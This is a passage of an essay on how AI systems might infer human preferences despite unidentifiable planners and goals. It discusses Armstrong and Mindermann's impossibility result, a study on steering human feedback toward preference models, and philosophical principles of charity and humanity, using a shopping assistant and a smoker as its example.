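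A person's corrections also come from their planner. If a shopping assistant leaves cigarettes out of a man's order and he tells it to put them back, he may be correcting its mistake or giving in to temptation. The assistant could ask him again in the evening, but this helps only if it assumes that his evening answer is a better guide to what he wants. An observer with the wrong view of sincerity can discount the statements that would correct it, as in the story of the alien Alice.

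Armstrong accepts that labelling people's lies and biases for a system only gives it more human answers, which may themselves be biased. He proposes that people first teach the system to recognise the main emotions and stories they care about, then let it ask its own questions. This would give it a better starting point for interpreting the answers, though other people might choose different emotions and stories.

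### Teaching people to answer as the model expects

Researchers can try to make people's answers fit the planner model instead of fitting the model to people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026), using a delivery game. A vehicle earns 50 points for reaching a goal and one for each coin, and loses one for each move. They taught participants these rewards, then asked them to compare short sections of different routes.

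Suppose the goal is ten moves away, each move loses a point, and each coin earns one. Route A takes three moves to collect two coins and ends eleven moves from the goal, while route B goes three moves straight towards it. The *partial return* model compares the points earned so far, −1 for A and −3 for B, and predicts that 88% of people will prefer A. The *regret* model compares how far each route falls short of the best possible play. If the coins are not worth a detour, A falls two points short and B does not fall short, so the model predicts that 88% will prefer B. A program using the wrong model could take a sensible preference for B as evidence that people dislike coins.

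Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's answers fit a chosen model better by showing them the relevant score, training them to calculate it, or rewording the question. For instance, to encourage answers based on partial return, they asked which path had better immediate outcomes instead of which path people preferred. They tested whether these answers fitted the model better than a control group's did, and whether a program learned better rewards from these answers.

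| Change | Model | People, changed/control | Answers fitted better? | Better rewards learned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the score | Partial return | 39/42 | Yes | Yes |
| Display the score | Regret | 43/42 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people | Partial return | 10/10 | Yes | No |
| Train people | Regret | 10/10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people, then switch games | Partial return | 10/10 | Yes | Yes |
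| Train people, then switch games | Regret | 10/10 | No | Yes |
| Reword the question | Partial return | 9/9 | Yes | Yes |
| Reword the question | Regret | 9/9 | Not significantly | Yes |

The last column is based on the researchers' reading of performance curves, and most of the groups were small. Displaying the score had clear effects but is impossible in practice because it requires knowing the rewards the program is meant to learn. Training is more practical but can be tiring, and the researchers suspect this is why training in the regret model did not carry over to a new game. People in the control group already followed the regret model fairly closely without any training.

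They also reworded the question for a game with random outcomes. One wording was meant to move answers towards a third model, which is based on changes in expected return. It did not move them significantly towards that model, but it did towards the regret model. Small changes in wording can therefore influence people in ways the designers did not intend.

This approach assumes that an intervention changes how people express their wants without changing the wants themselves. That was safe to assume in a game where the researchers had set the rewards, but it would be harder to check for someone's views on smoking. The approach also works only for answers that people give on request. Teaching a man to compare two routes in the way a program was designed for will not change how he buys cigarettes.

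### Acting while several planners remain possible

An observer that cannot determine which planner a person has can keep several possibilities and choose an action that is acceptable under all of them. Suppose the shopping assistant is deciding what to do about the man's cigarettes, and the outcomes have these invented values for him:

| Action | If he wants to smoke | If he wants to quit |
|---|---|---|
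| Add them automatically | 10 | −10 |
| Leave them out | −10 | 10 |
| Ask him to confirm them | 8 | 0 |

If he is equally likely to want to quit or not, adding them and leaving them out both have an average value of zero, while asking has an average value of 4. If his remarks have raised the probability that he wants to quit to 77%, leaving them out averages 5.4 and asking only 1.8. An assistant trying to avoid the worst outcome would still ask, giving up 3.6 points on average to eliminate the risk of losing 10.

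*Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) proposes that when sources of evidence conflict, and each may rest on a wrong model, a system should consider a broader range of possible rewards. This makes the system less likely to act on a serious mistake but gives it less guidance about what to do. Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers could instead favour the errors that do the least harm, such as assuming a person has more options than they do rather than fewer.

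A cautious assistant has to be selective about which planners it considers. If it gave equal weight to each planner-reward pair (p, R) and its reverse (−p, −R), the rewards would cancel out, and every action would have an average value of zero. To prefer one action over another, it has to exclude the reversed planners or give them less weight.

A list of candidate decision processes can also be too narrow. An artificial agent might consider ten versions of its own planner with different discount rates, none of which allows for giving in to temptation. All ten could imply that a man who smokes wants to smoke, so the agent would see no reason to ask him.

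## Whether the prior removes the normative assumption or moves it

An assistant that uses its own planner to infer what a smoker wants must first identify that planner correctly. Suppose two shopping assistants, Plus and Minus, behave identically in every situation. Plus describes itself as a planner p with a reward function R, and Minus describes itself as −p with −R. Both descriptions fit, because −p(−R) = p(R). By its own description, Plus usually achieves its goals, while Minus usually acts against its own goals.

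Both assistants watch the smoker and assume he plans as they do. Plus looks for a reward function H that its own planner would turn into his policy π, so that p(H) = π. Minus needs a reward function that −p would turn into π, and −H is one, since −p(−H) = p(H) = π. The same step works for every H that Plus finds, so Minus ends up with the same list of candidates with all the signs reversed. If both assistants initially thought each reward function exactly as likely as its reverse, then:

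P(−H | π) for Minus = P(H | π) for Plus

If Plus is 90% sure that the man wants to quit, Minus is 90% sure that he wants to smoke. They behave alike and have seen the same evidence, so only the labels they put on themselves can explain the disagreement. A shared belief that most smokers want to quit would bring their estimates closer, but that belief is also an assumption about what people want.

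Plus and Minus also disagree about far more than cigarettes. When the man eats lunch and catches his train, Plus infers that he is getting what he wants, while Minus infers that he wants to go hungry and miss his train, and fails at both every day.

### When a wrong label does harm

Suppose each assistant now shops for the man by feeding the goal it inferred into its own planner. Plus follows the policy p(H), and Minus follows −p(−H), which is the same policy. Both buy cigarettes in the morning and none in the evening, as he does, because Minus's mistake about itself cancels its mistake about him.

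The cancellation ends when someone tries to improve on the man's choices. If an engineer replaces both planners with a perfect one, Plus maximizes H and stops buying cigarettes altogether, while Minus maximizes −H and buys them in the evening as well. Minus also implies many more corrections, because under Minus the man defeats himself at nearly everything.

An observer can therefore use its own decision process to imitate somebody without labelling any part of that process correctly. It needs correct labels to do better than imitation, which is where Christiano thought a model of people's mistakes became necessary. The self-derived prior still requires an assumption about which behaviour counts as a mistake, but the observer now makes that assumption about itself instead of the person it is observing.

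### Four places where an assumption remains

Plus and Minus differ in how they label themselves. Reading their own code would not necessarily resolve the difference, because an algorithm does not specify what its parts mean. For example, both might find a number in their code that is high for some outcomes and low for others, which Plus would label "reward" and Minus would label "cost".

The observer must also judge whether the other agent is similar. For exact copies, this is nearly an ordinary factual question, because few people would deny that two identical agents in identical situations have the same kind of goals. Near copies are harder. Suppose the man's wiring matches the assistant's except for one reversed connection between the part that rates options and the part that acts. We could say that he has the assistant's goals R and a reversed planner −p, or the assistant's planner p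 and reversed goals −R. Both descriptions imply the same behaviour, since −p(R) = p(−R). Even with a complete list of the physical differences between two agents, we may not be able to tell whether they differ in their planners or in their goals.

An observer that projects its values as well as its planner has to match its own objects of desire to the other agent's. We can write this as:

R_man(s) = R_observer(φ(s))

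Here φ translates the man's situation, s, into a situation the observer knows how to value. EMOTE needed a similar assumption, that its two agents were analogous. A robot that values a full battery might translate the battery as food, sleep or money, and each translation gives the man a different goal. An observer that projects only its planner onto the man avoids some of this ambiguity, but it still needs a list of things he might want.

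The translation also has to handle the word "I". Armstrong's example is someone who thinks, "If someone is drowning, I should help them." He expects this to break down into a wish that the person be helped and a wish to get the credit for helping. A machine that copied only the first wish would carry out the rescue itself. Armstrong thinks the machine should first try to enable the human to do the rescue, and step in only if that fails. This is sensible, but it depends on how much we think the wish for credit should count.

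Finally, the observer must decide whether a tendency it shares with the other agent is an error or a value. Suppose the observer is a human who also smokes, plans exactly as the man does, and has labelled his own beliefs correctly. He still has to decide whether the morning cigarette is a lapse or one of life's pleasures. He will judge the man's cigarette as he judges his own, but even a perfect resemblance between them doesn't show that his judgment is right.

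Some of these cases have a practical test. In the discussion of *How an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable*, a commenter suggests that if we point out a chance of profit to people and they take it, we can reasonably conclude that they hadn't noticed it. The commenter accepts that it may be very hard to establish what somebody has noticed, since a person could have seen an opportunity long ago, taken a better one and forgotten about it. The test also works only for errors of ignorance. The smoker already knows that the shop sells cigarettes and that they are bad for him, so we learn nothing by pointing out either fact.

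In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) worry that any list of known human biases will leave out important ones, and that a system left to learn the biases for itself has nothing to stop it from learning the wrong ones. They propose a more general constraint, *resource rationality*, which assumes that people make good use of limited time, memory and thought. Under this assumption, somebody who buys the first insurance policy on a page is saving effort, and we can infer that he would take the cheaper one if comparing policies took no effort. This handles many biases with one assumption, but I doubt it would do as well with the smoker, who may have thought about his habit for years.

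Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would also question whether the smoker has a settled preference. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, negotiated by the people affected. A shopping assistant might then ask before adding tobacco to a regular order because we expect that of good assistants, without having to decide what the smoker really wants. The people negotiating the standard would still have to decide how much weight to give a customer's morning instructions, but they would do so openly.

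### The debate about a non-human Alice

If people already make these assumptions about one another, perhaps a machine can copy them, so that nobody has to work out the right ones from first principles. Armstrong proposes this in the last of his posts on Alice the poker player, *Figuring out what Alice wants*. He describes learning human values as "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", because people's models of one another are so similar.

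A reader asked why learning how people infer values should be easier than learning the values themselves. The reply in the discussion was that a method of inferring values works for everyone, but we can't learn anything about other people's values from one person's. According to the same reply, the method is also part of the *definition* of human values, which do not exist independently of how people model one another.

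Neither point satisfied the critics. Learning one method instead of billions of sets of values saves computation, but the system still has to learn the method from something. Defining values by people's judgements is also a problem, because the judgements can be wrong. Suppose I think you want X, but with better information and long reflection I would conclude that you want Y. A machine that copies my present judgement will pursue X. To arrive at Y, it has to know how my thinking is limited. This is the original problem of separating an agent's errors from its goals, except that the agent is now me instead of the smoker. One participant suggested extracting the method from somebody's brain and running it for a long time, so that it would eventually reach Y. That might work if more thinking reliably improves people's judgements of one another, but this is another assumption.

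The most damaging objection was that people's methods of inferring preferences are just as unidentifiable as their preferences. People's statements about one another, such as the mother's remark about the drunk uncle, are also behaviour, so a machine would need an assumption before it could learn anything from them. Another comment made the same point about data. Any record from which a machine might learn about human mistakes is probably part of the human policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem already applies to an observer who knows the whole policy.

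Armstrong accepted much of this. He called his sentence about extracting people's assumptions somewhat poorly phrased and agreed that extraction was no easier than finding the preferences directly. But he did not think finding them was impossible. He hopes to find mental models in the brain, together with their labels of better and worse, and calls these *proto-preferences*. For example, a man might picture himself at sixty, out of breath on the stairs, and feel that this would be bad.

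Armstrong's critic replied that the impossibility result applied unchanged to proto-preferences. Armstrong answered that his method avoids the result by looking inside the algorithm, as with the poker programs. The method then needs the normative assumption that these internal labels, suitably combined, correspond to what the agent really prefers.

*Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* suggests that brain scans could be the human equivalent of reading the code, since they can partly show how a brain handles particular concepts and images. The critic predicted that neuroscientists would mostly say their models and data were not good enough and would not be in ten years. Armstrong conceded that his appeal to neuroscience might have been a bit glib and belonged mainly with "science fiction superpowers". He still expected that neuroscience could establish some things, such as whether people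 are truthful when they say they regard anchoring as a bias.

The critic also had doubts about how to use proto-preferences after finding them. A machine that copied somebody's model of engineering, along with the labels in it, would also copy that person's mistakes about engineering. If it searched through far more possible actions than the person ever considers, it would often apply the labels to strange cases where they work badly. Somebody would also have to decide whether reflexes express values. Armstrong says they don't, but that people's attitudes towards their own reflexes do. The critic was nevertheless more optimistic about this approach to learning values than about any other.

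I think the critic wins the argument about identifiability, since Armstrong gave up the claim that extracting people's assumptions is a shortcut. He kept the more modest and more defensible claim that internal evidence narrows the possibilities, and that we then use an explicit assumption to choose among the rest.

Another comment in the same discussion suggests that people probably model others by simulating them, so the only assumption to extract would be something like "humans are humans". If so, people have no compact set of rules about human planning for a machine to extract. Their knowledge of human planning is in their own planner, which they run on the other person's situation. A machine that copied only the instruction to treat others as it treats itself would run its own planner instead of a human one.

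Armstrong's later research agenda keeps the idea of labelled models. According to the description of his interview on the Future of Life Institute's *AIAP* podcast, the AI does most of the work of inferring preferences, but people have to supply the right assumptions, definitions and methods. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's Research Agenda v0.9* describes a system that collects simple preferences, such as that A is better than B, each tied to the model the person was using at the time. The system sorts these by level, so that "I want a cigarette" is below "I want to stop wanting cigarettes", then combines them from the top down and updates its procedure after each level.

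This makes it easy to find the assumption that decides the smoker's case. If higher levels come first, his wish to be rid of the craving shapes how much the craving counts. Armstrong would not discard the craving, since he prefers to keep even overruled proto-preferences at a very low weight. A designer who combined the levels from the bottom up might reach the opposite conclusion from the same brain scans.

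### Why moving the assumption may still be progress

Moving the normative assumption from a stranger to an artificial observer makes it easier to examine. Designers can pause an assistant, read its memory and run it again with one number changed, which they cannot do with the smoker. If raising the number attached to tea makes the assistant go to greater lengths to get tea, they have good reason to classify that number as reward.

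However, the planners that are easiest to label are often the least like ours. A short search program with a separate table of rewards has clear labels but hardly resembles a person. A network trained on human writing may resemble people much more, but nobody can look up which of its numbers are its goals. A designer who chooses a simpler observer to get clearer labels may therefore weaken the case that the observer resembles people.

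Another of Armstrong's reasons for optimism is that a complicated goal need not require a complicated assumption. He imagines a rule that searches an agent's program for a *scorer*, which turns the agent's history into a number, and a *chooser*, which takes the scorer and the history and returns an action. The rule also requires a guarantee that the agent always acts by running the chooser on the scorer. If it finds all this, it reports the scorer as the agent's reward function. Otherwise it reports a reward of zero. The rule might fit on a page even if the scorer were a billion lines long.

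No rule can check these conditions in every program, because there are endless ways to disguise what code does. On a human brain, Armstrong's rule would return zero. He hopes for a longer rule, designed for humans, that could rely on a lot of knowledge about how people work and wouldn't have to make sense for anything else. It could still be much shorter than a description of human values.

The rule would also get Minus wrong. As stated, it requires only that the chooser *use* the scorer, which a program does if it calculates costs and picks the lowest. Under the rule, we would conclude that the program wants high costs. We could fix this by adding a line requiring the chooser to usually pick actions that lead to higher scores. The added line is a familiar normative assumption that agents are mostly effective, but it is short enough for anybody to read and dispute. Its shortness is no reason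 to believe it, though, because a rule for inferring the reverse of every scorer would be only slightly longer.

Some people think the worry is exaggerated because every inference needs a prior. David Hume pointed out that no observation can establish that the future will resemble the past. Unless we assume that it will, we can't infer from a thousand sunrises that the sun will rise tomorrow. We readily make that assumption, and it is hard to see why an assumption about goals should trouble us more.

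One important difference I see is that observing the smoker may never show whether Plus or Minus is right, because they can make the same predictions about him for the rest of his life. Someone who assumed that the sun rises only on weekdays, by contrast, would discover the mistake on Saturday. If Minus's assumption is wrong, Minus harms the man it is trying to help and interprets his protests with the same reversed planner.

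One of Armstrong's readers partially answered this by arguing that the concept of preference is useful because it improves predictions. Knowing what people want helps us predict how they will change their plans when they learn something new. Suppose the smoker finds his usual shop closed. An observer with only a record of his past purchases won't know what he will do, but one who knows he wants cigarettes can predict that he will try the petrol station, even if he has never been there. The reader concluded that an AI would probably find the concept useful for the same reason we do.

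The argument works against the indifferent planner, which treats behaviour as a bare list of actions. Real observers see only a small part of anybody's policy, and an observer that thinks in terms of goals can fill in more of the rest. But the argument does not work against Minus, which also predicts the trip to the petrol station, by assuming that the man will again act to get what he least wants. Prediction gives an observer good reason to track some quantity that people's actions tend to increase, but it does not by itself show that this quantity measures what they want, or which of their actions are lapses.

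In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a few assumptions are enough for a machine to grasp how people understand one another and to separate a brain's beliefs, preferences and biases. In his pessimistic scenario, these are so entangled that even many labelled examples will not separate them. Language models have given the optimists some support. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* quotes Nate Soares, who wrote in 2016 that safely extracting human preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task, and argues that GPT-4 was already pretty good at it. Models can give sensible answers to everyday questions about what people want, and nobody had to write down the human assumptions for them first. But they learned those assumptions from people, who are sometimes wrong about each other. A model that had learned from buyers to call the owner of a mug greedy would accurately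 model human judgement but still misjudge the owner.

### Charity and humanity towards strangers

Philosophers of language met a similar problem when they asked how anyone could understand a speaker of a completely unknown language. In *Radical Interpretation*, Donald Davidson (1973) observed that the sentences a person accepts as true depend on both what the words mean and what the person believes. Suppose a stranger points at a tram and says a word. If she recognises it as a tram, the word may mean "tram", but if she mistakes it for a bus, the word may mean "bus". The interpreter needs to know either her belief or her meaning to work out the other.

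Davidson's solution was the *principle of charity*. The interpreter assumes that the stranger's beliefs are mostly true and mostly consistent, by the interpreter's own standards. With those beliefs fixed, the interpreter can infer what the stranger means. This closely resembles the assumption of optimal behaviour in IRL, which fixes the planner so that the reward function can be inferred.

Richard Grandy (1973) objected in *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* that charity can give people too much credit. In his example, Paul arrives at a party and says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. The only person in view with a martini glass is drinking water from it and is not a philosopher. In the garden, where Paul cannot see him, a philosopher is drinking the party's only martini. It is far more natural to think that Paul means the man in front of him and is wrong, since we would have made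 the same mistake, than to make his remark true by taking it to be about the man in the garden.

Grandy therefore proposed a *principle of humanity*, which tells the interpreter to choose the interpretation on which the relations among a person's beliefs, desires and surroundings are "as similar to our own as possible". We predict other people by considering what we would do with their beliefs and desires, and this works only if their minds work much like ours. Grandy's principle is in effect a self-derived prior over planners. Charity favours interpreting the smoker as acting sensibly, and therefore as wanting to smoke. Under the principle of humanity, an interpreter who has given in to temptation, by breaking a diet for example, will take seriously the possibility that the smoker is doing the same.

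David Lewis (1974) gives the interpreter much more information. In an article also called *Radical Interpretation*, he imagines that we know every physical fact about a man named Karl and asks what would then determine Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings. He answers with a set of constraints, which require that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does and that they be roughly those we would have had if we had led his life. Lewis sees that this makes our own opinions the standard, and he accepts it. He is also confident that the constraints would suffice. If somebody proved that all the known constraints allowed two perfect but different interpretations of Karl, he would take it as proof that we had not yet found all the constraints.

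In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis argues that fitting a person's behaviour is not enough, because we can take any beliefs and desires that fit it and twist both so that the changes cancel out and the result fits just as well. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pair works the same way, but it twists desires and planning instead of desires and beliefs. Lewis's remedy was to favour natural contents, such as a basic desire for a long life, over contents such as a desire for a long life unless one was born on a Monday, in which case for a life lasting an even number of weeks. This excludes gerrymandered goals but not −R, because avoiding a long life is about as natural a content as seeking one. To exclude the reversed pair, Lewis needs his other constraints, that Karl has good reasons for what he does and wants roughly what we would want.

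These principles might be empirical generalisations that happen to be true of the creatures we meet, or they might be part of what it means to have beliefs and goals. Davidson took the second view. He thought that if we cannot interpret a creature's behaviour as showing mostly true and consistent beliefs, we have no reason to say that it has beliefs at all. On this view, the principle of charity could not turn out to be false of people, so an interpreter needs no evidence for it.

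I find this convincing as a response to Minus. If a thermometer's reading fell every time the room got warmer, we would conclude that someone had printed its scale upside down, not that it was always wrong. Similarly, an agent that reliably works hard to bring something about, and adapts to obstacles, does not want the opposite in any useful sense of "want". If that is right, Minus's account of the man who eats lunch every day is the ordinary account with the labels reversed, not a rival theory.

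The smoker, by contrast, buys cigarettes in the morning and walks past the shop in the evening, so he succeeds about half the time whether we say he wants to smoke or to quit. A rule that agents must be *mostly* rational allows both interpretations. Davidson himself accepted that people sometimes act against their better judgement, and wrote about how that is possible. The meaning of "want" can therefore rule out an agent that is always wrong, but it doesn't determine which of an ordinary person's actions are wrong, and those are the cases where the person could use help.

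Resemblance to the interpreter also seems unlikely to be part of what having goals means. If a robot that never tires applied Grandy's principle to the nurse who skipped a safety check, it would conclude that she cares little about the patient, while a colleague using the same principle would conclude that she was exhausted. If resemblance to the interpreter were part of the meaning, both would be right, and what the nurse wanted would depend on who was interpreting her.

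Treating resemblance as evidence is more plausible, and the quality of that evidence depends on how similar the interpreter really is to the person being interpreted. Grandy's "our own" referred to human beings interpreting other human beings. To follow the principle as he intended, a robot would have to compare the nurse with other people, and learn what they are like from some source besides itself.
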